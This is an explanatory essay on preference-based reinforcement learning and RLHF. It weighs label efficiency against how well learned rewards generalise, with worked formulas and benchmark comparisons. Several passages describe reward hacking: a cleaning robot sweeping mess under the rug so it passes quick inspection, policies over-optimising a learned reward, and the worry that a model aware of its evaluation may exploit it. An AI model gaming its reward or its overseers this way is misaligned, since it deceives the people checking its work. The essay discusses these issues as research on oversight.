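# Is label efficiency the wrong target for preference-based alignment research?

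## How systems learn goals from comparisons

Preference-based learning gives a machine a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. A person looks at two samples of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these choices, a program fits a scoring rule that matches them, and the machine trains to score well under that rule.

Learning from comparisons is useful because many goals are hard to write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to each thing the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to get high numbers. This works well for a video game with a score, but much less well for household work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple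 formula can capture roughly what a person wants from such a task, but a robot can then score well without doing what the person wants.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning goals from comparisons to two groups that independently proposed it in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). Early systems relied on hand-coded features and handled only small problems. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with deep neural networks and applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. The modern method dates from that work. The name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came later, and the literature uses both names interchangeably, but they are still useful for distinguishing researchers who mostly study simulated robots and games (PbRL) from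 those who train language models (RLHF).

### The loop, with a running robot

One example is the cheetah, a two-legged robot that exists only in a physics simulator. The human judge received a one-line instruction: "the robot should move to the right as fast as possible."

The policy is the rule that maps what the robot senses to how it moves its joints. It starts as a neural network with random settings, so the robot flails. The program cuts the motion into clips of a second and a half and shows the judge two of them. The judge picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. Each recorded judgement is one preference label. A label takes three to five seconds, so 700 take a bit under an hour. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their labels on clips of the untrained robot flailing.

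A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the clips people preferred have higher totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that total. The robot might begin to shuffle rightwards, for example. This behaviour supplies new clips, the judge labels some of them, the program refits the reward model, and the policy trains on the new version. In practice these steps run in parallel, and the program asks for labels less often as training goes on.

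The program can also choose which pairs to send for labeling, which is called active selection. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamplings of the same labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent out the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

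Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the results were poor. In Pong, a reward model fitted only to early play sometimes captured just half of the goal. The policy avoided losing points but never scored any, which led to endless identical rallies. The early clips contained nothing that would correct this behavior.

With the full loop, training on 700 human labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robot tasks. The experimenters could make this comparison because the simulator has its own reward function, called the ground-truth reward, which they hid from the learner and used only for scoring. A program that consults this reward can also stand in for the human judge, as a simulated teacher, and produce labels instantly and for free. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from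 half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, though each human result came from a single run. The method also worked where no ground truth existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human labels, which took less than an hour to provide.

### From choices to scores

The step from "this clip is better" to a number rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It treats every clip as having a hidden total reward R, the sum of the reward model's outputs over the clip, and it makes the chance of preferring clip A to clip B depend on the two totals:

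P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Suppose the reward model gives clip A, a clumsy trot, a total of 3.0, and clip B, a stumble, a total of 1.5. Then exp(3.0) is about 20.1, exp(1.5) is about 4.5, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers the trot is 20.1 / 24.6, or about 82%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 103.0 and 101.5 would give the same 82%. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict each player's chance of winning.

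To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) · ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

Here μ records the label, which is 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. If the judge preferred the trot, the pair adds −ln 0.82, about 0.20, to the loss. If the judge preferred the stumble, it adds about 1.70, and training shifts the network's settings to bring the two totals closer together or reverse their order. Because judges make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, with either clip equally likely to be chosen. This lowers the 82% to 79% and keeps any prediction from rising above 95%.

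This loss includes only clips that somebody compared, so the reward for any other behaviour depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The loss also measures how well the reward model predicts comparisons, although the model is used to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies.

### How language models differ

For a language model, the policy maps a prompt to an answer, and the judge compares answers instead of clips. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to tune the language model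 for higher reward. The ranking and tuning could have been repeated many times, but most of the comparisons came from models that had only been through the imitation stage. It is also standard to add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

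Researchers now also study how often to repeat the loop. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares an offline version that gathers every label before any training, a periodic version that starts afresh after each 25,600 choices, and online versions that update both networks after every 64 choices. Many teams also use AI models to produce preference labels, and Lambert says in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

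Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the penalised objective: for any reward, one can write down the policy that is optimal under it. They ran the formula backwards. If a policy π is optimal, the reward it implies for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = β · ln [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

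where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with the language model's own probabilities in place of a reward model's output. Training on it raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones in a single stage. There is still a reward, implicit in the policy, and it can still go wrong: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods of this family can be pushed too far, much like those with a separate reward model.

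### What label efficiency counts

Each method's results can be plotted as a curve of the policy's score against the number of labels. Label efficiency compares these curves, which can be done in two ways.

One way to compare methods is to fix a score and count the labels each method needs to reach it. Asghari and colleagues do this, reporting that their algorithm, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matches offline training on 200,000. Their score is a win rate, the average probability that a judge prefers the new model's answer to the starting model's. The judge, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also supplied the training labels. Another way is to fix the number of labels and compare scores, as *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) does in a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL).

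The same result can look very different when reported as a higher score for a fixed number of labels than when reported as fewer labels for a fixed score. Suppose one method scores 80 after 500 labels, while a rival scores 78 after 500 and reaches 80 only after 2,000. The first method's advantage is two points at 500 labels, or a fourfold reduction in the labels needed to score 80. The flatter the rival's curve, the larger this multiple becomes, and if the rival levels off at 79, the multiple is undefined. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction, with one million labels matching the performance of a billion, by extrapolating their curves well beyond the labels they collected.

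The number of labels a learner requests is also only one measure of its efficiency. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, distinguish it from how much computation the learner needs and how much it loses through poor choices while it interacts with the environment. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a run took 50 million steps in the game and about a day of computing, which cost around $25. The 5,000 or so labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

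These quantities can vary independently. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, gave the cheetah from one million to eight million steps of practice with the same number of comparisons. Other techniques reduce several of these quantities at once. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the robot first explores without any labels, so that the earliest clips already show varied movement worth judging. The program also rescores all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so that old steps stay usable. The exploration mainly reduces the number of labels needed and the rescoring mainly reduces the number of steps, although the two interact. For language models, the nearest thing to an environment step is a sampled answer. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show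 that prompts, sampled answers and labels each contribute their own error, and that no number of answers per prompt makes up for too few prompts.

So a claim that a method is "efficient" means little until one knows what it saves. Label efficiency, strictly, concerns the comparisons alone.

### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

A reward model learns from one set of behaviours and then has to score others. Researchers call the unfamiliar ones off-distribution, or out of distribution, a term that covers at least three situations.

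The most studied distribution shift arises during training, when the policy reaches new behaviour by optimising the reward. Suppose the labelled clips show a simulated cheetah shuffling and trotting, and a million steps later it discovers that it can slide along on its back. The reward model will score the sliding even though no label covers it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in language models, where the reward model trains on answers from the starting policy, then scores a policy that drifts further away with every update. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect of this drift using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation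 as the stage where further increases in the learned reward reduce the true reward.

New environments or prompts differ because the change comes from outside. The cheetah might face a hill, or a chatbot's users might ask questions very unlike those in the labelled set. Rafailov and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, in which models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. The DPO model's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a model trained by ordinary RLHF. On Reddit posts, the figures were about 61% and 57%. The reference summaries changed along with the articles, so the drop does not measure lost accuracy. The test also scores the policies, so it gives only indirect evidence about the rewards behind them.

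Tang and colleagues put these two kinds of shift into one inequality. On a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most

C(prompts) × C(policy) × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training data)

Each C equals 1 when nothing has shifted and grows with the mismatch. With a training error of 0.05, a prompt factor of 2 and a policy factor of 3, the learned reward could be off by as much as 0.30. This is a worst case, and the real error may be far smaller. The formula requires the labelled data to cover, however thinly, everything the policy now does. If the policy produces answers that could never have appeared in the labelled data, the formula puts no limit on the error.

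The remaining case is a new learner trained on the same reward. The experimenter freezes the reward model and keeps the environment the same, but trains a fresh policy from random settings. This policy may pass through clumsy movements that the original learner left behind early on and that few labels cover, or it may reach places the original never visited. McKinney and colleagues check for this with a retraining test, scoring the new policy by the ground-truth reward. They accept that the result may not matter to someone who wants one policy for one environment and plans to discard the reward model, but it does matter to anyone who hopes to reuse the reward with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of network.

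Researchers who prioritise label efficiency argue that careful human judgement is the scarce input, so a method that reaches the same score with fewer labels is better. Critics respond that a system can score well in the training setting without having learned the right goal. They would judge methods by off-distribution accuracy, meaning how well the learned reward agrees with the intended one on behaviours and situations unlike those that people labelled.

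## How feedback saved became the standard measure

Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning were trying to save labels before they had a shared benchmark. Christiano and colleagues had reported how many labels their tasks took, and *PEBBLE*, published in 2021, has the words "feedback-efficient" in its subtitle. But without a common benchmark, it was hard to compare methods from different papers. Lee and colleagues published one, B-Pref, the same year. They described the field's goal as training an agent to behave as a human teacher wants "using as few queries as possible", where a query is a request for one preference label.

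### The B-Pref benchmark

B-Pref has four tasks, all in simulation. A two-legged robot and a four-legged one must learn to walk, and a robot arm must press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. Human judges would slow the testing of new algorithms, so a simulated teacher gives the labels. Earlier studies had used a teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote a program that can imitate several human failings. It chooses between clips by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to their true rewards, with two added settings, β and γ. β multiplies each clip's total reward and controls how reliable the teacher is. With β = 1 the formula is unchanged, with β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and in the limit of infinite β it always picks the better clip. γ controls the teacher's memory. The program multiplies each step's reward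 by γ once for every step that follows it in the clip. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip counts for less than 1% of what the last step does.

The program also has an error rate, ε, and two thresholds, one for refusing to judge and one for calling a tie. The six standard teachers are the perfect one and five that each depart from it in one way:

| Teacher | Departure from perfect judgement | Setting |
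|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 |
| Stoc | Chooses by chance, favouring the better clip | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Refuses to judge when both clips are poor | Skip threshold above 0 |
| Equal | Calls a tie when the clips are close | Tie threshold above 0 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | γ = 0.9 |

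Each threshold is a tenth of the reward an average clip earns under the current policy, so the thresholds rise as the robot improves. If the policy earns a reward of 400 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 20, and the Equal teacher labels two clips a tie whenever their rewards differ by less than 2.

The benchmark's score is the normalised return:

normalised return = (average true return of the policy trained on preferences) / (average true return of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward)

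A policy that earns 600 where ordinary reinforcement learning earns 800 therefore scores 0.75. For the robot arm, the success rate replaces the return. Lee and colleagues measure feedback efficiency by comparing scores at several label budgets. For PEBBLE, these were 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels for the walking robots and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm.

B-Pref also measures how well methods cope with bad labels. PEBBLE beat an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method in most environments, but both often did poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. In a test of active selection on the four-legged robot, choosing the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about gave better policies than choosing at random, even though more of those pairs were ties.

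All of these scores describe the policy, and B-Pref has no score for the learned reward itself. Lee and colleagues did plot the learned reward against the true one over time while a trained policy acted, and they judged the two "reasonably well-aligned". But the plots cover only the trained policy's own behaviour. In their limitations, they raise the question of whether learned rewards hold up in environments with different physics or starting positions.

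### Fewer labels for robots

Much of the later work builds on PEBBLE's unlabelled exploration and rescoring of old experience. SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) all aim to get more from each human judgement. SURF adds labels that the reward model generates when it is confident. RUNE sends the robot to explore where several reward models disagree. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates fit the labels.

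Small label budgets left plenty of room for improvement. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) found that PEBBLE scored 0.74 on the walker with 500 labels but only 0.21 with 50. They traced part of the problem to the reward model, which ordinarily scores each step on its own, using the robot's state and action but no information about what the action leads to.

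Their remedy, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict what happens next. This training needs no labels, so the program can use every step the robot has taken. The reward model then reuses the predictor's learned representation and adds a single simple layer that turns it into a reward. Each time labels are due, the program updates the predictor before selecting the pairs to label.

Metcalf and colleagues report that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500 on three walking and running tasks. Their results support this best on the four-legged robot, where REED scored 0.83 with 50 labels and PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. REED scored lower than PEBBLE on the walker (0.66 against 0.74) and the cheetah (0.70 against 0.86), although individual runs varied by about 0.2 in either direction. The gains were smaller for the robot arm. With 2,500 labels on the button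 task, the better version of REED scored 0.49 and PEBBLE scored 0.37, while the other version of REED failed to learn a usable representation.

These scores differ slightly from B-Pref's, despite the shared name. Lee and colleagues compared policies once training had levelled off, whereas Metcalf and colleagues averaged the ratio over all of training. A method that learns quickly therefore scores higher on the later measure, even if its final policy is no better.

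Another way to save labels is to avoid asking people to judge obviously bad behaviour. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) collect 50,000 steps from a robot that moves at random, assign them all the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model on them before any human is involved. The robot also practises on these steps, so that the first clips the judge sees show something new. Some of the assumed rewards are wrong. Random movement earned the cheetah robot almost nothing, but a few of the four-legged robot's random steps earned close to 1, although the method assumed 0.

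They added this stage, called SDP, to four existing methods on nine tasks. It produced a statistically significant improvement in either the final score or the area under the learning curve in 23 of the 36 combinations, and it never significantly hurt performance. The comparison was fair in that every method had the same number of labels and access to the same random data. The authors describe the result as a gain in feedback efficiency, although, unlike REED's, it is not a multiple of labels saved.

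Muslimani and Taylor also tested SDP on people. They surveyed 45 preference-learning papers from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, and found that fewer than half reported tests on anyone other than the authors. Their own study had 16 participants, who gave 40 labels on a pendulum swing-up task or 48 on a harder version with a moving cart. On each task, SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures. The researchers chose tasks that were easy by the field's standards to keep sessions to about an hour and a half.

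At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, took aim at overfitting. Suppose a label favours clip A over clip B. The usual loss keeps falling as the gap between their learned totals grows, so the ideal gap is infinite. With only a hundred labels, a reward model can become wildly overconfident about the few pairs it has seen. STAR tells the reward model to aim for a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The ideal gap then becomes

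ln [(1 − ε) / ε]

which is about 2.9 when ε is 0.05. Lee and colleagues had tried the same softening in B-Pref, as a way to cope with mistaken labels, and saw only marginal gains. Bai and colleagues used a teacher that makes no mistakes, and found that removing the softening lowered the cheetah's return from about 714 to 609.

STAR also changes how it trains the policy. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and they tend to overestimate it for actions they have rarely tried. STAR makes a second, more conservative estimate using only steps in the robot's memory, and penalises the policy for departing from it. On the cheetah, this cut the overestimate to 7%, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF.

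The paper mainly claims that STAR improves feedback efficiency, performing 34.8% better than the best earlier method, MRN. This figure compares scores at the same number of labels. Averaged over six tasks, with between 100 and 4,000 labels each, STAR scored 0.941 and MRN scored 0.698. This does not mean that STAR needs 34.8% fewer labels, and the average alone does not show how many labels MRN would need to match STAR's score. The paper also reports a 29.7% gain for learning from fixed datasets with human labels, but its results table shows STAR only about 3% to 5% ahead of the strongest rival on those tasks.

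### Fewer labels for language models

Researchers who train language models have adopted the same goal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system can match or beat standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

For each prompt, 30 language models write an answer. A group of small neural networks predicts how good each answer is and how uncertain that prediction is. The system uses these predictions to pick two answers, and an AI judge rates both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions. The answer with the higher average rating is marked as preferred. The system then updates its predictions and moves to the next batch of prompts.

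How the system picks the two answers matters most. Many earlier methods look for the best answer, so they often end up comparing two good ones. Melikidze and colleagues look for pairs that are far apart in quality. Their DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Suppose answer A has a predicted quality of 2.0, give or take 0.2, answer B has 1.0, give or take 1.0, and answer C has 0.5, give or take 0.2. A could be as high as 2.2 and B as low as 0, so the largest plausible gap is 2.2, between A and B. The system sends that pair to the judge, even though C has the lowest prediction. Their other rule, DRTS, gets a similar effect by drawing random guesses from the predictions and pairing the best answer under one guess with the worst under another.

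The team then fine-tuned a model on the resulting pairs using DPO and tested it on four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended chat. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.127 with DRTS, 0.120 with DeltaUCB and 0.046 with random pairs. Three established methods that select for good answers or for uncertain pairs did worse than random, raising the score by between 0.016 and 0.023.

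The one-sixth figure comes from these benchmarks, where models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older methods. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

The size of the saving also depends on the unit. Melikidze and colleagues count pairs, but their method has a judge rate two answers for each pair, while the original UltraFeedback procedure has it rate four. Their 10,000 pairs therefore require 20,000 ratings and 60,000 of the older kind require 240,000, so their method uses one-sixth as many pairs but one-twelfth as many ratings. Only people who use the method later would get this saving, because in the experiments the judge rated answers to every prompt in advance so that the team could compare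 many selection rules. The saving also leaves out the computation needed to generate 30 answers per prompt.

The ranking of DeltaQwen, one of the rival methods in this study, depends heavily on the choice of score. DeltaQwen uses no labels. It pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's answer is better. Fine-tuning on these pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.137, slightly more than DRTS. Judged only by policy quality per label, DeltaQwen is unbeatable. But reward models trained on its pairs were the worst in the comparison. They improved by 0.100 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. DeltaQwen also did much worse when the team replaced DPO with two other fine-tuning algorithms.

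Researchers have also studied in theory how many labels a learner needs. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a fixed pool of prompts, each with two answers. They assume that a list of numbers describes each pair of answers, and that a weighted sum of those numbers gives the true difference in quality between the two. The learner must, with high probability, find weights that rank the answers in every pair correctly, using as few labels as possible.

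Earlier theory mostly told the learner to ask about the pairs with the widest uncertainty. Zhao and Jun point out that this can waste labels. Suppose the learner estimates one difference at 3, give or take 2, and another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the true value is almost certainly above zero, so the learner already knows which answer is better. The second could fall on either side of zero. Their simpler algorithm therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

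(margin of error) − (size of the estimated difference)

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Their main result is a limit on the number of labels that depends on the particular pool. The key quantity in it is

ρ* = min over labelling plans of max over pairs [ (remaining variance of the estimate) / (true difference)² ]

A labelling plan divides the labels among the pairs, and the variance measures the uncertainty that remains after one label's worth of effort under that plan. The hardest pair determines how many labels are needed. If the true difference on that pair is half as large, it takes about four times as many labels to settle. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can do much better, in the sense that the leading term in the number of labels is within a constant factor of a lower bound, provided the true differences are not too large.

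They give an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the rest are easy. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The two language-model papers give nearly opposite advice. Zhao and Jun would collect labels on near-ties, while Melikidze and colleagues would collect them on pairs that are far apart. Each choice makes sense given what the paper measures. Ranking every pair correctly requires resolving the close calls, where the errors are, whereas fine-tuning a model may benefit from the cleaner signal of an obvious contrast. The number of labels a method needs therefore depends heavily on what the labels are for.

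### Tests outside the training setting

Some of these papers test their results beyond the setting in which the system was trained. Among those in robotics, Metcalf and colleagues come closest to testing the learned reward directly. In an appendix, they freeze the reward and use it to train new policies. On the walker, with both REED and PEBBLE, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the ones that had learned alongside the reward. The researchers suspect that both rewards had overfitted to the steps they were trained on. On the four-legged robot with more than 200 labels, new policies trained on REED's reward did better than the originals and, to the researchers' surprise, learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. With PEBBLE's reward, whether the new policies on that robot did better or worse than the originals depended on the number of labels. The environments stayed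 the same, so the test doesn't show whether the rewards would work in new ones.

Muslimani and Taylor used data from other tasks to prepare the reward model, but not to test it. For example, they prepared a reward model for walking with data from a robot learning to stand, which worked about as well as data from the walking task. A simulated teacher then gave labels on the new task as usual, and the score came from that task alone. Bai and colleagues plotted learned against true reward on two tasks, as Lee and colleagues did, again using behaviour from the trained policy. They also taught simulated robots four new skills, including a backflip, from 50 human labels each, but these skills have no true reward to compare against.

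Melikidze and colleagues do the most testing on unfamiliar material. Their four benchmarks use questions from outside the training prompts, and RewardBench 2 scores a reward model directly. But that reward model is separate from the fine-tuned policy, because DPO trains the policy without a reward model. They also repeated the experiment with three other collections of prompts, training new models each time. This shows that the selection rules work on different data, but it is little evidence of how well any one learned reward generalizes.

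Zhao and Jun target the accuracy of the learned reward, and they criticise earlier work for checking only whether a reward model can find the best answer. Their guarantee covers the pairs in the original pool. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

| Paper | What counts as a label | Who gives it | Main score | Test outside the training setting |
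|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Choice between two clips, or a tie | Six simulated teachers | Policy's true return or success rate, relative to training on the true reward | None; the authors list new environments as unexplored |
| Metcalf and colleagues, REED | Choice between two clips, or a tie | Simulated teachers | Same ratio, averaged over training | Retraining test in the same environments |
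| Muslimani and Taylor, SDP | Choice between two clips, or a tie; ratings of single clips in some experiments | Simulated teacher; 16 people in a separate study | Policy's true return or success rate, and area under the learning curve | Reuses data from related tasks, but scores only the target task |
| Bai and colleagues, STAR | Choice between two clips, or a tie | Simulated teacher; people for the fixed datasets and new skills | Policy's true return or success rate | Plots of the learned reward, on the trained policy's own behaviour |
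| Melikidze and colleagues, ActiveUltraFeedback | One pair of answers, ranked by their ratings | AI judge | Four benchmarks for the policy, one for a separate reward model | Yes, on benchmark questions from outside the training prompts |
| Zhao and Jun | Choice between two answers | Human annotators, in the theory | Correct ranking of every pair in a fixed pool | Guarantee covers only the pool |

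## The case for saving labels: careful human judgement is scarce

The argument for saving labels predates the benchmarks. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, including scalable oversight. This problem arises when a designer can tell good behaviour from bad but can't check very often, so the system has to generalise to the cases nobody checked. Amodei and colleagues worried that "bad extrapolations from limited samples" could cause harm.

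"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designer wants to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer relies on quicker questions, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on both, although a thorough inspection would catch it.

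Amodei and colleagues proposed to study this as a form of reinforcement learning in which the robot sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the experimenter scores it on all of them. In one version, the robot can ask to see the reward on particular attempts, and the aim is to need few requests and little training time. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, showing the reward on a random tenth of the attempts, and working up to tasks where a person supplies the reward directly. One method they listed was training a model to predict the reward, which Christiano, a co-author, did with human comparisons a year later.

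This is close to what B-Pref measures, but the inspection that Amodei and colleagues wanted to ration takes hours, whereas a judge needs only seconds to compare two clips of the cheetah. Labels that quick to produce are hardly scarce, so the case for saving them has to rest on more than the cost of labelling a simulated robot's behaviour.

### How much care each judgement gets

Scalable oversight later acquired a second meaning. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. On that definition, the difficulty is that people may be unable to judge the output at all. Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the human time oversight requires is the more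 central difficulty. He expects AI systems to take many actions, each of which a person could understand, but only after more time than anyone can spare.

A discussion under his post gives an example from software, in which a developer asks an AI model to fix a bug and the model writes code, runs tests and submits the change. A reviewer has to rate the change and check that it doesn't add a security hole, which means understanding the tests, parts of the surrounding code and perhaps everything the model did along the way. In practice, a company has to set a review budget per action rather than spend everything on one change, and that budget determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can find.

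The number of labels a learner needs largely sets this budget:

time per label = expert hours available / labels needed

If a model can learn from fewer labels, experts can spend longer judging each one at no extra cost. Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 hours of expert time. If the model needs 60,000 labels, experts can spend one minute on each. If a better algorithm learns as much from 6,000, they can spend ten minutes on each, and if 1,000 are enough, they can spend an hour. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best way to train powerful ones may be with "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use today.

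Whether the extra care is worthwhile depends on the kind of mistakes hurried labels contain. Random mistakes tend to cancel out. If five reviewers are each right four times in five, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A learner that sees many similar examples gets a comparable benefit without any votes, so 60,000 quick labels may be good enough if the mistakes are random. But suppose a security hole takes half an hour to find. Nearly every one-minute reviewer will approve the code, so a majority vote will be wrong too, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to score such code highly. Collecting more one-minute labels will only make the model more confident in the error. The case for saving labels is strongest for mistakes like this, because only spending more time on each label can fix them.

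*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. The argument for saving labels therefore applies to tasks that people can judge, but only slowly. AI assistance might widen that range of tasks. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they had done unaided.

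Paying for an hour of labelling doesn't guarantee an hour of care, either, because the labeller may copy an AI assistant's answer. *Open Problems* reported in 2023 that knowledge workers were increasingly outsourcing their work to chatbots. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) therefore treats label quality as dependent on how the labeller is paid. In its scheme, some tasks are traps in which the assistant's answer is deliberately wrong, and labellers earn a bonus for getting those tasks right. The bonuses, the traps and a flat fee per task all come out of the same budget, so part of any saving would have to be spent on making sure that labellers take care.

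Careful labels also arrive slowly, and Shlegeris notes that online training works worse when labels come late. Some of the largest reported savings, including those of Asghari and colleagues, depend on frequent updates. If each label took an expert an hour, the system would need dozens of experts working in parallel or would spend most of its time waiting.

### How much alignment data will developers need?

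The arithmetic depends on the number of labels falling far enough to make a real difference. In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, a co-author of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, raised this question in a post titled "How much alignment data will we need in the long run?" He thought the answer should affect what researchers work on now. If training takes a lot of data, developers will have to delegate the labelling, so they need good instructions, quality control and defences against people who insert errors on purpose. If it takes very little, they can scrutinise every example and perhaps even involve the public in choosing the examples.

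Hilton gave several reasons to expect that less data will be enough. Larger models learn from fewer examples, especially after pre-training on large amounts of text. Quality may matter only in the last few rounds of tuning. Models might also mostly figure out for themselves which outputs are good for people, with little human data. In the extreme case, a model could learn all about the evaluation process without labels, then need only a handful of human examples to learn that its goal is the result of that process. Once a model is capable enough to understand the instruction to do what people intend, conveying that instruction takes very little information.

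Hilton also gave reasons on the other side. Reinforcement learning from scratch can take tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master a simple video game, so the number of samples needed may start very high. The scaling laws for models trained from scratch have separate terms for model size and amount of data, which implies that making a model bigger can reduce its need for data only so far. These laws don't apply directly to pre-trained models, but Hilton expected some lower limit there too. Teaching a model how its evaluation works could also make it more likely to exploit the evaluation. And as models take on harder and more specialised work, there may be more to tell them about how to do it.

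Hilton leaned towards the view that alignment will not need much data in the long run, but left the question open. One commenter proposed aiming for a few hundred hours of human feedback, to keep the extra cost of alignment low. Hilton replied that recent systems had already used thousands of hours, and that developers would probably be willing to spend more than 1% of their total training costs on alignment, which could pay for far more feedback. If that is right, money may limit the supply of careful judgement less than the argument assumes, though the supply of people who can judge specialised work is harder to expand.

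He also expected developers to end up collecting many rough labels and a few good ones. They would then have to decide how to divide the budget between the two.

### Mixing one-dollar and ten-cent labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024) ran an early experiment on that question in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced a correct label at $1 and an unreliable one at $0.10. These prices are notional, and Mallen and Belrose say the labels they have in mind would cost orders of magnitude more.

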